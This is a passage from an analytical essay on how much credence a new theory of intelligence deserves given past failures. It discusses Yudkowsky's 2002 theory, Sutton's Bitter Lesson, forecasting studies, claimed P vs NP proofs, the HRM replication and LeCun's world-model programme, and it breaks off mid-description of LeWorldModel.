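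Judging a theory as part of a different field also changes how often false theories succeed, which can matter more than the overall success rate. Suppose half of all new theories in machine learning lead to a method that works, but so do 40% of the false ones, because a method can work for reasons its inventor misunderstood. If true theories always succeed, a new theory has a 17% chance of being true, and success raises this to only 33%. A theorist who asks to be judged as part of machine learning, rather than by the record of grand theories, may get a higher prior, but a working method will be weaker evidence that the theory is true.

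## Can a theory escape the record by explaining why its predecessors failed?

Besides asking to be judged as part of a different field, a theorist can argue that earlier theories of intelligence failed for reasons that don't apply to the new one. The clearest version of this argument is at the end of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper.

Yudkowsky imagined a theorist who identifies what caused past theories to fail and shows that the new theory lacks those causes. They have to include both the scientific errors and the psychological errors behind them, and together they must be enough to explain what went wrong. Yudkowsky granted that the list of causes might still be incomplete and that the new theory might still fail. If something killed his own theory, he wrote, it would be "a new and different dragon". But he thought that meeting these conditions would be enough to stop counting the earlier failures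 against the new theory.

He admitted that his paper did not fully meet this standard. He had wanted to explain what earlier researchers were looking at when they oversimplified, why the mistake appealed to them and spread, and how it led to the results people saw. He had room to analyse only a few well-known failures, so at most he had shown that his theory avoided the causes of *some* past failures.

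### Physics envy and the theory of 2002

Yudkowsky blamed many of the failures on "physics envy", the search for a single simple process that would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain a wide range of physical phenomena. He thought most of AI's first fifty years had gone into this search. Researchers would pick one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and ignore nearly everything else.

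He also thought physics envy made researchers throw away useful work. Before Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered its results significant, though controversial, but almost nobody reused its design, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc. He thought the field had treated the design as a failed hypothesis instead of a part it could reuse.

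He expected intelligence to be complicated because it evolved. He quotes the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argue that evolution has no tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles. Each change has to be useful immediately and work with what is already there. He therefore expected the mind to consist of many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of the body.

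This argument is more convincing about brains than about how to build a machine. Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced all of the brain's complexity. A simple procedure could likewise build a mind, even if the finished mind has no simple description.

In an announcement on Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky presented the paper as his institute's "shot at" a general theory of intelligence. He called the theory deliberative general intelligence and described five levels, each built on the one before:

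1. **Code** is what the programmer writes directly. The equivalent in people is neurons and their circuits.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision, which the programmer can largely design in advance.
3. **Concepts** are patterns learned from experience. A concept can recognise things and can also change a mental image, as when someone imagines red grass.
4. **Thoughts** combine concepts, often in the form of a sentence, to build a particular mental image.
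5. **Deliberation** consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design something.

When Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. On his account, the concept "triangular" first contributed a shape, rather than a colour or a line width. A flat triangle did not fit a solid bulb, so it became a pyramid. Sharp glass edges could cut someone, so the edges became smooth. This took less than a second, and he could observe very little of it.

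A program that stores "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels has nothing for these steps to operate on. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to imitate such high-level thinking without building the levels beneath it, and the second worst was to write in by hand what a machine should learn for itself. Both criticisms apply to Cyc, whose programmers wrote down facts about the world for a system that could not see or imagine any of it.

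He insisted that the five levels had to be the right ones, with the right modalities and concepts. This caution is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since anyone could blame the failure of a machine based on it on the wrong choice of levels. He also acknowledged that he had described the parts of a mind without explaining how to build them.

### How much does removing a flaw help?

Suppose a theory of intelligence can fail in five independent ways, and a typical theory has an even chance of avoiding each. Its chance of success is then (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If its author shows that it avoids three of these failures, only two remain, and the chance rises to (1/2)², or 25%.

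But if there are five more fatal flaws that nobody has listed, the theory starts with a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Avoiding the same three flaws raises this only to (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

| Flaws nobody has listed | Chance before the diagnosis | Chance after ruling out three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

In every row, the diagnosis makes the theory eight times as likely to succeed. Whether that makes it a good bet depends on the flaws nobody has listed, and the diagnosis provides no information about them.

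Yudkowsky requires that the listed causes be sufficient to explain past failures, but a list can meet that requirement and still omit other causes. A single fatal flaw is enough to make a theory fail, so its other flaws can go unnoticed. In this model, about 90% of failed theories have at least one of the three listed flaws if there are five flaws in all, and about 88% do if there are ten. In either case, a historian with 20 failed theories could blame the listed flaws for about 18 of them.

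The number of failures is also weak evidence of how many flaws there are. Twenty failures in a row have a probability of 53% if there are five flaws and 98% if there are ten, a ratio of less than two to one.

Neural networks had a second obstacle behind the first. Once backpropagation had solved the training problem, they still lacked enough data and computing power.

The calculation so far assumes that the diagnosis is correct. If the three supposed flaws were harmless, avoiding them would not raise the theory's chance. If a reader thinks the diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong, the theory's chance with five flaws in all is halfway between 3% and 25%, or about 14%. With ten, it is about 0.4%. In general, a diagnosis with probability *q* of being right multiplies the theory's chance by 1 + 7*q*, which is 4.5 if *q* is one half and 2.4 if it is one fifth.

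A wrong diagnosis can also lead the theorist to discard something a successful theory needs. In the worst case, a theory based on a wrong diagnosis is certain to fail. The multiplier is then 8*q*, so following the diagnosis makes success less likely if *q* is below one in eight.

### Rival explanations of the same failures

The cause of failure is hard to identify from the failed programs alone, because they had so much in common. Yudkowsky noticed this when he criticised researchers for trying to build intelligence without any senses. He pointed out that the failed programs also couldn't recognise faces or walk on two legs, so their failure didn't show that the lack of senses was to blame. He thought his criticism needed a specific account of what the senses contribute to thinking, which his theory was meant to supply.

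Other people have explained the same history differently. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, blamed sloppy thinking. One mistake he described was the "wishful mnemonic", in which a programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND and then starts to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested renaming it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. Yudkowsky used much the same test against programs that store knowledge as a network of labels. If someone replaced all the labels with random names, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

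A second mistake was to assume that a program should represent knowledge in a form close to English sentences. The third was to find the faults in version I of a program and act as if this were the same as having written version II, which McDermott mocked, as Ireson-Paine recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. This criticism is a problem for anyone who defends a new theory by explaining why earlier ones failed, including Yudkowsky, whose paper explained what was wrong with earlier programs and described a better one that nobody had built.

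Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a related explanation in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She attributed AI researchers' overconfidence to four fallacies:

- Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- A system has the abilities that its name, or the name of the test it passes, suggests. This is McDermott's wishful mnemonics.
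- Intelligence resides entirely in the brain, so a machine can have it without a body.

McDermott and Mitchell mostly explain why researchers believed too much, not why their machines failed. Someone can avoid every wishful name and still have the wrong theory. Avoiding these mistakes makes a theorist's report of the results more trustworthy, but does less to make the theory true. McDermott also expected people in other fields to have equally bad faults. If he was right, and those fields succeeded anyway, such faults can't be the whole reason that AI did not.

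In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argues that the machines fell short because researchers relied too much on their own knowledge. They worked as if the available computing power would stay the same, which would have made building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power grew enormously in little more time than a typical research project takes, and general methods that could use it did far better.

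Sutton's examples include chess, where most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. He found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster.

Yudkowsky and Sutton therefore give a theorist nearly opposite advice. Yudkowsky thought researchers had made their designs too simple and should work out the many specialised parts of a mind, whereas Sutton thinks they design too much of their programs themselves and should leave more to general methods. Marvin Minsky's view was closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, he blamed AI's limitations largely on the search for "unified theories" and denied that there is one best way to represent knowledge or solve problems.

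The disagreement is clearest in Yudkowsky's parable about a world where nobody knows how addition works. Researchers there try to build an adding machine by entering facts one at a time, such as "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven". They would need about 18 billion billion entries to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers. Some hopeful futurists say earlier projects failed because computers were too weak. Yudkowsky meant their explanation as a joke, but Sutton later gave a similar one for real AI.

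Yudkowsky conceded that his parable does not prove that AI researchers made the same mistake. The parable also leaves out the option of using the extra computing power to let a machine discover how to add. In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small neural network on a form of addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and later developed a procedure that nobody had programmed and that worked on new examples.

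Sutton and Yudkowsky both think the contents of a mind are extremely complex, which is Sutton's reason for not building them in by hand. Yudkowsky also wanted machines to learn their concepts. They disagree mainly about how much of a mind's organisation the designer has to work out and how much a general learning procedure can find.

Sutton's history has weaknesses too. He chose his examples knowing which methods had won. One of them, Deep Blue, also used a good deal of built-in human chess knowledge. His examples are all narrow tasks, so extending them to general intelligence risks the first of Mitchell's fallacies. The General Problem Solver doesn't fit his account well either, because it used a general search method but depended on people to formulate each problem.

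Still, the two men's instructions can't both be right, and a theorist in 2002 could have found a persuasive case for either. Someone who gave each diagnosis a 50% chance at the time should have lowered their credence in any theory built on just one of them.

### How the diagnosis looks after large neural networks

Yudkowsky's paper appeared as a book chapter in 2007, but no notable AI system has come from it. He later wrote on his website that he no longer considered the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it was a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. This is a partial retreat, since he had written the paper to show that his approach was promising enough to justify funding an attempt to build a mind.

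A good explanation of failure should also distinguish the failures from the successes, and physics envy does this badly. The perceptron was a single simple idea, but so, largely, is the approach behind today's language models, in which developers use one general training procedure to adjust billions of weights. Someone in 2010 who dismissed every project that relied on one simple principle would have dismissed the approach that later produced the most broadly capable systems so far.

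Language models also count against Yudkowsky's view of the senses. Models trained only on text learned to write, program and answer questions across many subjects without anything like the visual system he thought a mind would need. A defender can say that the text came from people who could see, or that these models still lack abilities that depend on imagery, but those replies support only a weaker claim than the one he made in 2002.

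Other parts of his diagnosis have held up much better. He was right that people should not write a machine's concepts by hand and that bare labels leave out most of what a concept contains. A neural network represents a word as a long list of numbers learned from examples, and these numbers affect how the word combines with others. He was also right that a capable system would be complicated inside, though he did not expect that a fairly simple training procedure could create so much of the complexity.

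In a November 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic systems would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* reproduces a summary of that post, and the summary describes logical systems and neural networks as just two of many possible designs. It would therefore be unfair to portray Yudkowsky as a supporter of symbolic AI who missed neural networks.

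His defenders add that he rejected only the argument that neural networks would be intelligent because they resemble the brain. He was right to reject it, because sharing one feature with the brain doesn't guarantee sharing its abilities, and the 2002 paper remarks that early networks resembled an earthworm's brain at most. In 2008 the best neural networks could do little more than read handwritten digits, and few researchers expected the progress that followed. His defenders also say that his main objection was that nobody could understand such networks well enough to make them safe, but that is a separate issue from whether they would work.

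This defence is correct about the argument from resemblance, but Yudkowsky's doubts went further. In the 2002 paper, he grouped neural networks with search trees and other standalone tools that "are not substitutes for intelligence". He accepted that people could train them on any problem easy enough for the available computing power, but said this was different from general intelligence. The qualification about computing power turned out to be very important. In another 2008 post, he listed running the most advanced neural network algorithms on powerful computers among the ways people convince themselves they can build an AI without understanding intelligence.

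He did not say that this could never work. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. He agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a talk the same year, he said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and guessed that AI smarter than humanity was between zero and two more breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer. So he no longer thought that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it.

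This shows that someone can give a careful and partly correct explanation of past failures and still be wrong about what will succeed. Nobody built a machine with his five levels, so it doesn't show that one would have failed.

### Testing an explanation of failure

Researchers can check an explanation of failure by fixing the supposed fault, changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the machine improves. Networks learned XOR once researchers trained several layers instead of one, which confirmed that training only one layer had been the obstacle.

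Sutton's explanation has passed a test of this kind since he published it in 2019. Developers trained much larger language models on much more text while keeping the basic design, and the models became far more capable. These results are better evidence than the examples he chose in hindsight, because they could have contradicted him. They still don't rule out other obstacles to general intelligence.

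A corresponding test of Yudkowsky's explanation would have taken a program that stored concepts as bare labels, added the levels he thought were missing, and measured the difference. He wrote in 2002 that he intended to build a mind on his theory as soon as his institute found the money. Without that mind or a smaller experiment, his readers had to judge the explanation by how well it fitted failures they already knew about.

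## How far can the content of a theory move a sceptic?

Someone who proposes a new theory of intelligence can object that past failures are irrelevant, because readers can examine the mechanism, derivations and results for themselves and point out any mistake. If these are right, it doesn't matter how many other theories were wrong.

Yudkowsky defended a principle of this kind in a 2007 essay about authority. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. Someone who hears only the claims should trust the geologist far more. But if both then give full technical arguments that are equally good, the geologist's reputation should hardly matter. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's opinion is evidence that a good argument exists, which a listener who has examined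 the argument no longer needs.

Philosophers and statisticians call this screening off. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a 9% chance. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. If a theory's reasons screened off the record of earlier theories in the same way, this would hold:

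**_P_(right | reasons, record) = _P_(right | reasons)**

The history of failed theories becomes irrelevant if the reasons for the new theory are conclusive and the reader can tell without error that they are. A flawless reader of a valid proof ends up certain of the theorem, whatever happened to earlier proofs. If the reasons are good but inconclusive, even a flawless reader needs a prior to combine them with. A real reader can observe only that the reasons seem sound. Reasons for a wrong theory can seem sound too, and the rarer right theories are, the more likely it is that the reader is looking at a wrong one.

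Suppose a reader accepts every right theory and one in five wrong ones. In a field where 1 theory in 50 is right, out of 1,000 theories the reader accepts all 20 right ones and 196 of the 980 wrong ones, so a theory the reader accepts has a 9% chance of being right. In a field where 1 theory in 5 is right, the reader accepts 200 right theories and 160 wrong ones, so the chance is 56%. The reader should therefore have very different credences in the accepted theories of the two fields, even though they seem equally convincing. The difference between the fields would be irrelevant only to a reader who never accepted a wrong theory.

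Yudkowsky made a similar qualification. He assumed a listener who knows enough to follow the technical arguments, and added that nobody can do without authority completely. An expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence, and judging a single step may take decades of experience. Both reasons for relying on experts are stronger for a grand theory of intelligence, which may draw on neuroscience, mathematics and computer science.

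### The most that being convinced can prove

The same reasoning sets a limit on how far a theory can move someone who only reads it. The evidence such a reader has is "I find it convincing", and its likelihood ratio is:

**_P_(convinced | right) / _P_(convinced | wrong)**

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a correct theory would convince the reader, divided by *f*, the share of wrong theories that would also convince them. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at most 1/*f*. If a fifth of wrong theories would convince the reader, the ratio is at most 5. A ratio of 5 raises a credence of 1 in 50 to about 9%.

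| Share of wrong theories that would convince the reader | Highest possible ratio | Highest credence, starting at 1 in 50 | Highest credence, starting at 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 4% | 33% |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 9% | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 17% | 71% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 51% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 67% | 96% |

A reader can reach even odds only if *f*, the share of wrong theories that would have convinced them, is no larger than their starting odds. Someone who starts by giving a theory a 1 in 50 chance of being right can end up thinking it more likely right than wrong only if fewer than about 1 in 49 wrong theories would have convinced them.

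Readers can estimate *f* by recalling wrong theories they studied before anyone knew the outcome, and counting how many they believed. People tend to remember their judgment as better than it was, but the exercise is still useful. More study should lower *f*. Muehlhauser, for example, guesses that he would have believed Simon and Minsky after 15 hours of study, but not after 40.

A second opinion on a theory helps less than it seems to, and it may add little if both readers have the same training and are impressed by the same elegant mathematics. Suppose each of two readers would accept one wrong theory in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would accept only 1 wrong theory in 25, and their agreement could raise a credence of 1 in 50 to at most 34%. If half of the wrong theories that fool one reader also fool the other, both would accept 1 in 10, and their agreement could raise the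 credence to at most 17%.

Theories that reach a reader have also usually persuaded someone already, such as an editor, a funder or a friend. The wrong ones are therefore more persuasive than the average wrong theory, which raises *f*.

### How well do people judge research by reading about it?

Psychologists and economists have measured this for smaller claims. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers predicted whether 103 published social science findings, most of them from psychology, would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The forecasters had links to the original papers and the plans for the new experiments. They answered a survey, then traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated, so the final price served as the group's estimate of the probability.

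The prediction markets were correct for 73% of the findings, and the average survey answer was correct for 66%. So reading a paper tells researchers something about whether its result is real. But the researchers were too optimistic, since the average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and only 49% did. In economics, the markets were correct for 11 of 18 findings. Predicting that every finding would replicate would have been equally accurate, because 11 did.

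These percentages can be converted into likelihood ratios by assuming that the forecasters were equally accurate about findings that replicated and findings that did not. Someone who is right 73% of the time then judges 73% of sound claims and 27% of unsound ones favourably, a ratio of 2.7. The true ratio for a favourable verdict was probably lower, because the forecasters tended to be optimistic.

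Experience does not reliably help people predict which research claims will hold up. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) had groups judge 100 claims about the pandemic, discuss them and revise their answers, then compared the answers with the results of 29 large replications. Groups with experience of evaluating such research classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, though the two did not differ significantly in average accuracy. Some earlier studies that Marcoci and colleagues review found worse results. In a survey about five experiments on mice from cancer biology, none of which replicated, experts who had published an average of about 90 papers each predicted the outcome correctly only 30% of the time. In another study, forecasters correctly predicted the results of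 half of 22 tests of whether an established theory would also apply in a new setting. This second task is more relevant to a grand theory of intelligence, which must apply in new settings, than predicting whether an old experiment will replicate.

In the most relevant study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training. They described each idea without its results and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority of the five experts picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, slightly below chance.

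With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly lie between about 34% and 64%, and the team had chosen the pairs to be challenging. Still, the experts don't seem to have shared much knowledge that happened to mislead them on these pairs, because they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Each sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins. Taking the best researcher on each topic raised the score to 60%, but this is biased upward because the team used the same pairs to identify the best researchers. People also often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

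A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and given a tool for finding related papers, got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the same idea when the team swapped the order of the two. Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the larger set. Training on a large record of which ideas had worked helped, but training the model to write out its reasoning before answering did not, perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was poor.

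| Who judged | What they judged | Correct | Likelihood ratio if errors were symmetrical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 103 social-science findings | 73% | 2.7 |
| The same researchers in surveys | 103 social-science findings | 66% | 1.9 |
| Experienced groups | 29 claims about the pandemic | 61% | 1.6 |
| Beginners | 29 claims about the pandemic | 69% | 2.2 |
| Majority of five AI researchers | 45 pairs of AI ideas | 49% | 1.0 |
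| Specially trained GPT-4.1 | 45 pairs of AI ideas | 64% | 1.8 |

A ratio between 2 and 3 would raise a credence of 1 in 50 to between 4% and 6%. Judging a grand theory might be easier than these tasks, because some grand theories contain mistakes that any specialist would notice, whereas the smaller claims had already passed review at a journal or conference (except for the pandemic claims, which came from preprints). It might also be harder, because a psychologist has seen hundreds of experiments succeed or fail, but nobody has seen a grand theory of intelligence succeed beyond dispute, so readers have had little chance to learn what a right one looks like.

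### Claimed proofs about P and NP

Theoretical computer science also has a long record of failed attempts, but its experts can judge a new attempt much more reliably. The P versus NP problem is whether P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, is the same as NP, the class of problems whose solutions they can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof either way.

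The mathematician Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of attempts to settle whether P equals NP, *The P-versus-NP page*, which had 116 entries when he last revised it in September 2016. Some entries are meant to prove that P equals NP, others that it does not, and a few that nobody can prove the answer. At least two contributors have each claimed to prove both that P equals NP and that it does not. Woeginger names only one paper on the list, by Mihalis Yannakakis, that experts have thoroughly checked and accepted. That paper shows only that one particular approach will never work. If 100 of the entries are failed proofs, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1 in 102 chance of being correct.

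In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a 103-page proof that P and NP differ. It was well written, showed a good knowledge of the problem's history and introduced new ideas from statistical physics. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist then at MIT, responded in a blog post titled *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*. He had not studied the proof in detail, but he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the Clay prize if Deolalikar won it for the proof. He explained that he had seen enough competent but unsuccessful attempts to foresee how this one would end.

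Aaronson stood to gain nothing if the proof failed, so his promise was not an ordinary bet. One commenter reasoned that if showing his confidence was worth $100 to Aaronson, he must give the proof about a 1 in 2,000 chance. In a later post, *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson said he had spent a sleepless night with the manuscript and weighed its arguments against the known obstacles. So he had used both the record and the content, though he had not checked the proof.

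Within about a week, other researchers had found fatal flaws. Aaronson then published the warning signs he looks for, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*:

1. The author can't immediately explain why the argument fails for similar problems that computers can solve quickly.
2. The argument takes no account of the known fast methods for solving problems.
3. It proves no easier results along the way.
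4. It does not yield the partial results that mathematicians already have.
5. It lacks the usual structure of lemmas, theorems and proofs, which makes errors easier to find.
6. It has no clear overview of how it overcomes the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts.
7. It depends on subtle points of descriptive complexity, a field that connects computation with logic.
8. In the first draft, the author already reflects on the meaning of the achievement and thanks those who made it possible.

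Aaronson thinks the first sign has refuted every attempt he has seen. In the problem 3-SAT, a computer has to satisfy a list of conditions that each offer three options, such as "Alice comes to the party, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Nobody knows a fast method that always works. If each condition offers only two options, the problem is 2-SAT, which computers can solve quickly, as MIT News explains. So if an argument that 3-SAT is hard works equally well for 2-SAT, it proves something false and must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.

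Someone who rejected every entry on Woeginger's list unread would have had an excellent record, so predicting that Deolalikar's proof would fail is not in itself evidence of good judgement. Aaronson's guess about where the mistake was is more impressive. The proof relied heavily on descriptive complexity, so he suspected an error in how it applied that field's results, and he was right. When a commenter complained that his seventh sign was unfair to the field, he agreed, but thought it still informative when other warning signs were present. He also warned against judging a proof by its author's credentials, a practice that has led mathematicians into catastrophic mistakes.

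Deolalikar's own confidence was a poor guide to whether his proof was correct. A year later, Lipton (2011) reported in *Deolalikar's Claim* that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and said a journal was reviewing it.

Whether to read a claimed proof is a different question from how much to believe it. Computational Complexity's *debunking proofs* (2009) describes no longer visiting websites that announce one, and says any such paper should begin by explaining how it gets around the known barriers. Richard Lipton's *in praise of pnp proofs* (2014) argues for looking at them anyway. Someone could hold either position and still think the next claimed proof is almost certainly wrong.

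Proofs are easier to check than theories of intelligence because mathematicians agree on what a valid step is, and one invalid step is enough to reject a proof as it stands. They also have test cases, such as 2-SAT, where they already know the answer. Few wrong proofs survive a careful check, so passing one can outweigh a terrible record. Suppose 1 claimed proof in 1,000 is right, and experts approve every right proof but only 1 wrong one in 10,000. A proof they approve then has a 91% chance of being right. Mathematicians checked and accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem despite more than three centuries of failed attempts, though only after he and Richard Taylor had repaired a gap in it.

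A theory of intelligence has steps such as "the neocortex uses one procedure everywhere, so a machine that copies it will be intelligent". No rule determines whether that step is valid, researchers disagree about what would count as success, and a missing detail may be a fatal flaw or a gap to fill later. A rough equivalent of the 2-SAT test is still available. If the same reasoning would have predicted success for the General Problem Solver or Cyc, something is wrong with it.

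### Which kinds of content deserve the most weight?

A sceptic should therefore give most weight to content that a wrong theory would rarely have. The percentages below are rough judgements, and each credence starts from a prior of 1 in 50.

| Content | Right theories that would have it | Wrong theories that would have it | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism, well presented | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
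| An explanation of known facts | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 4% |
| A working system that the theorist tested | 80% | 40% | 2 | 4% |
| A risky prediction that came true | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| An advantage that an independent team confirmed against a well-tuned rival | 80% | 5% | 16 | 25% |
| The same advantage in independent tests at much larger scale | 60% | 2% | 30 | 38% |

**Plausibility** ranks lowest because authors seldom publish a theory that looks implausible to them. **Explaining known facts** is only a little better, since the theorist could adjust the theory until it fitted them. An explanation of why earlier theories failed usually belongs here too. Such explanations deserve more weight if the same few assumptions explain many unrelated facts.

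A working system shows that the idea is clear enough to program, which many theories of the mind are not. But the theorist has usually chosen the tasks, and both the General Problem Solver and the perceptron worked on the tasks chosen for them. Success on hard tasks that somebody else had chosen would be stronger evidence.

A risky prediction is one that would probably be false if the theory were wrong. Fresnel's theory of light made one when it implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Lenat's prediction that Cyc would begin to teach itself was also risky, which is why its failure counted heavily against his theory. A prediction that AI will keep improving gives a theory almost no support, because most rival theories imply it too.

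Independent replication ranks high because so many results fail it. Large replication projects in the social sciences have confirmed only about half of the findings they repeated, according to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. Comparing a new method with a well-tuned alternative matters as much as having an independent team test it, since differences in tuning accounted for much of the advantage claimed for new optimizers.

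Gains that persist with scale are the evidence a wrong theory is least likely to produce. A lucky setting can help a small model, but it is unlikely to keep helping models a thousand times larger. Testing at that scale is expensive, so a right theory may go without this evidence for years, and a sceptic shouldn't treat its absence as a refutation.

The ratios in the table can't all be multiplied together, because some rows overlap. A theory that passes the large-scale test has also passed the smaller independent one, so its total ratio is 30, not 30 × 16. The theorist's own result adds nothing once an independent team has repeated it. A successful risky prediction about an unrelated matter would add new evidence, though. Combined with the large-scale result, it would give a ratio of 180 and a credence of 79%.

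### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Even strong evidence that a system works may be weak evidence for the theory behind it. In June 2025, Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose design it said was inspired by the brain. One module plans slowly while another works quickly on the details, and the paper presented this hierarchy as the key to the model's reasoning. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM reportedly solved 41% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

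ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked the claim on hidden tasks and published its analysis as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32%, which was impressive for such a small model. Some drop from its score on the public tasks was normal, because nobody had matched the two sets of tasks for difficulty. A model that had merely adapted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. So the main result was real, but it barely carried over to the harder ARC-AGI-2, where HRM scored only 2%.

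ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score. In the most important test, the team replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which might explain part of the gap.

Most of the benefit came from a part that had attracted less attention, an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for the model to improve. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass.

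ARC Prize also tested how much HRM learned from puzzles outside the test set. The original system trained on the worked examples of 960 puzzles, including the 400 it was later tested on, but never on the answers it had to give. When the team removed the other 560 puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of what HRM learned was specific to the puzzles in the test. HRM also identified each puzzle by a code used in training, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without further training. Both findings count against treating the score as a sign of general reasoning.

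The score could hardly show whether the hierarchy was responsible, however many times it was confirmed. The complete system contained both the hierarchy and the loop, so it would have scored about the same whichever of them produced most of the score. Replacing the hierarchy with an untuned transformer did distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that the hierarchy produced most of the score. The transformer might come so close one time in ten if that were true, and seven times in ten if it were false. The reader's credence should then fall to about 3%.

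Later researchers kept the loop but put less weight on the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler variant by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports changes that raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%, and treats the division into two modules as irrelevant to its analysis.

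## How would this reasoning apply to a theory proposed today?

Yann LeCun's research programme is a good test of this method because it is ambitious and unfinished, and its published experiments include both failures and successes. LeCun pioneered the neural networks that computers use to recognise images. He now argues that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He wants to build machines around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the machine's own actions.

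LeCun set out the programme in a 2022 position paper. Its abstract, which Benzon quotes in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an architecture and training methods for agents that learn as efficiently as people and animals. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) divided the machine into modules. One perceives the current situation, the world model predicts the results of possible actions, and another scores those results. The machine then searches for the actions with the best score.

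### How the machine predicts and plans

The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next image, including details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, explain that a JEPA predicts a compact description of the image instead. The description can record where a ball is heading and leave out the leaves.

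Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a particularly simple version, which learns like this:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current image into a list of 192 numbers, *z*ₜ.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this list and the machine's next action and predicts the list for the next image, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁.
3. The encoder turns the real next image into its own list, *z*ₜ₊₁.
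4. Training adjusts both networks to bring the two lists closer together.

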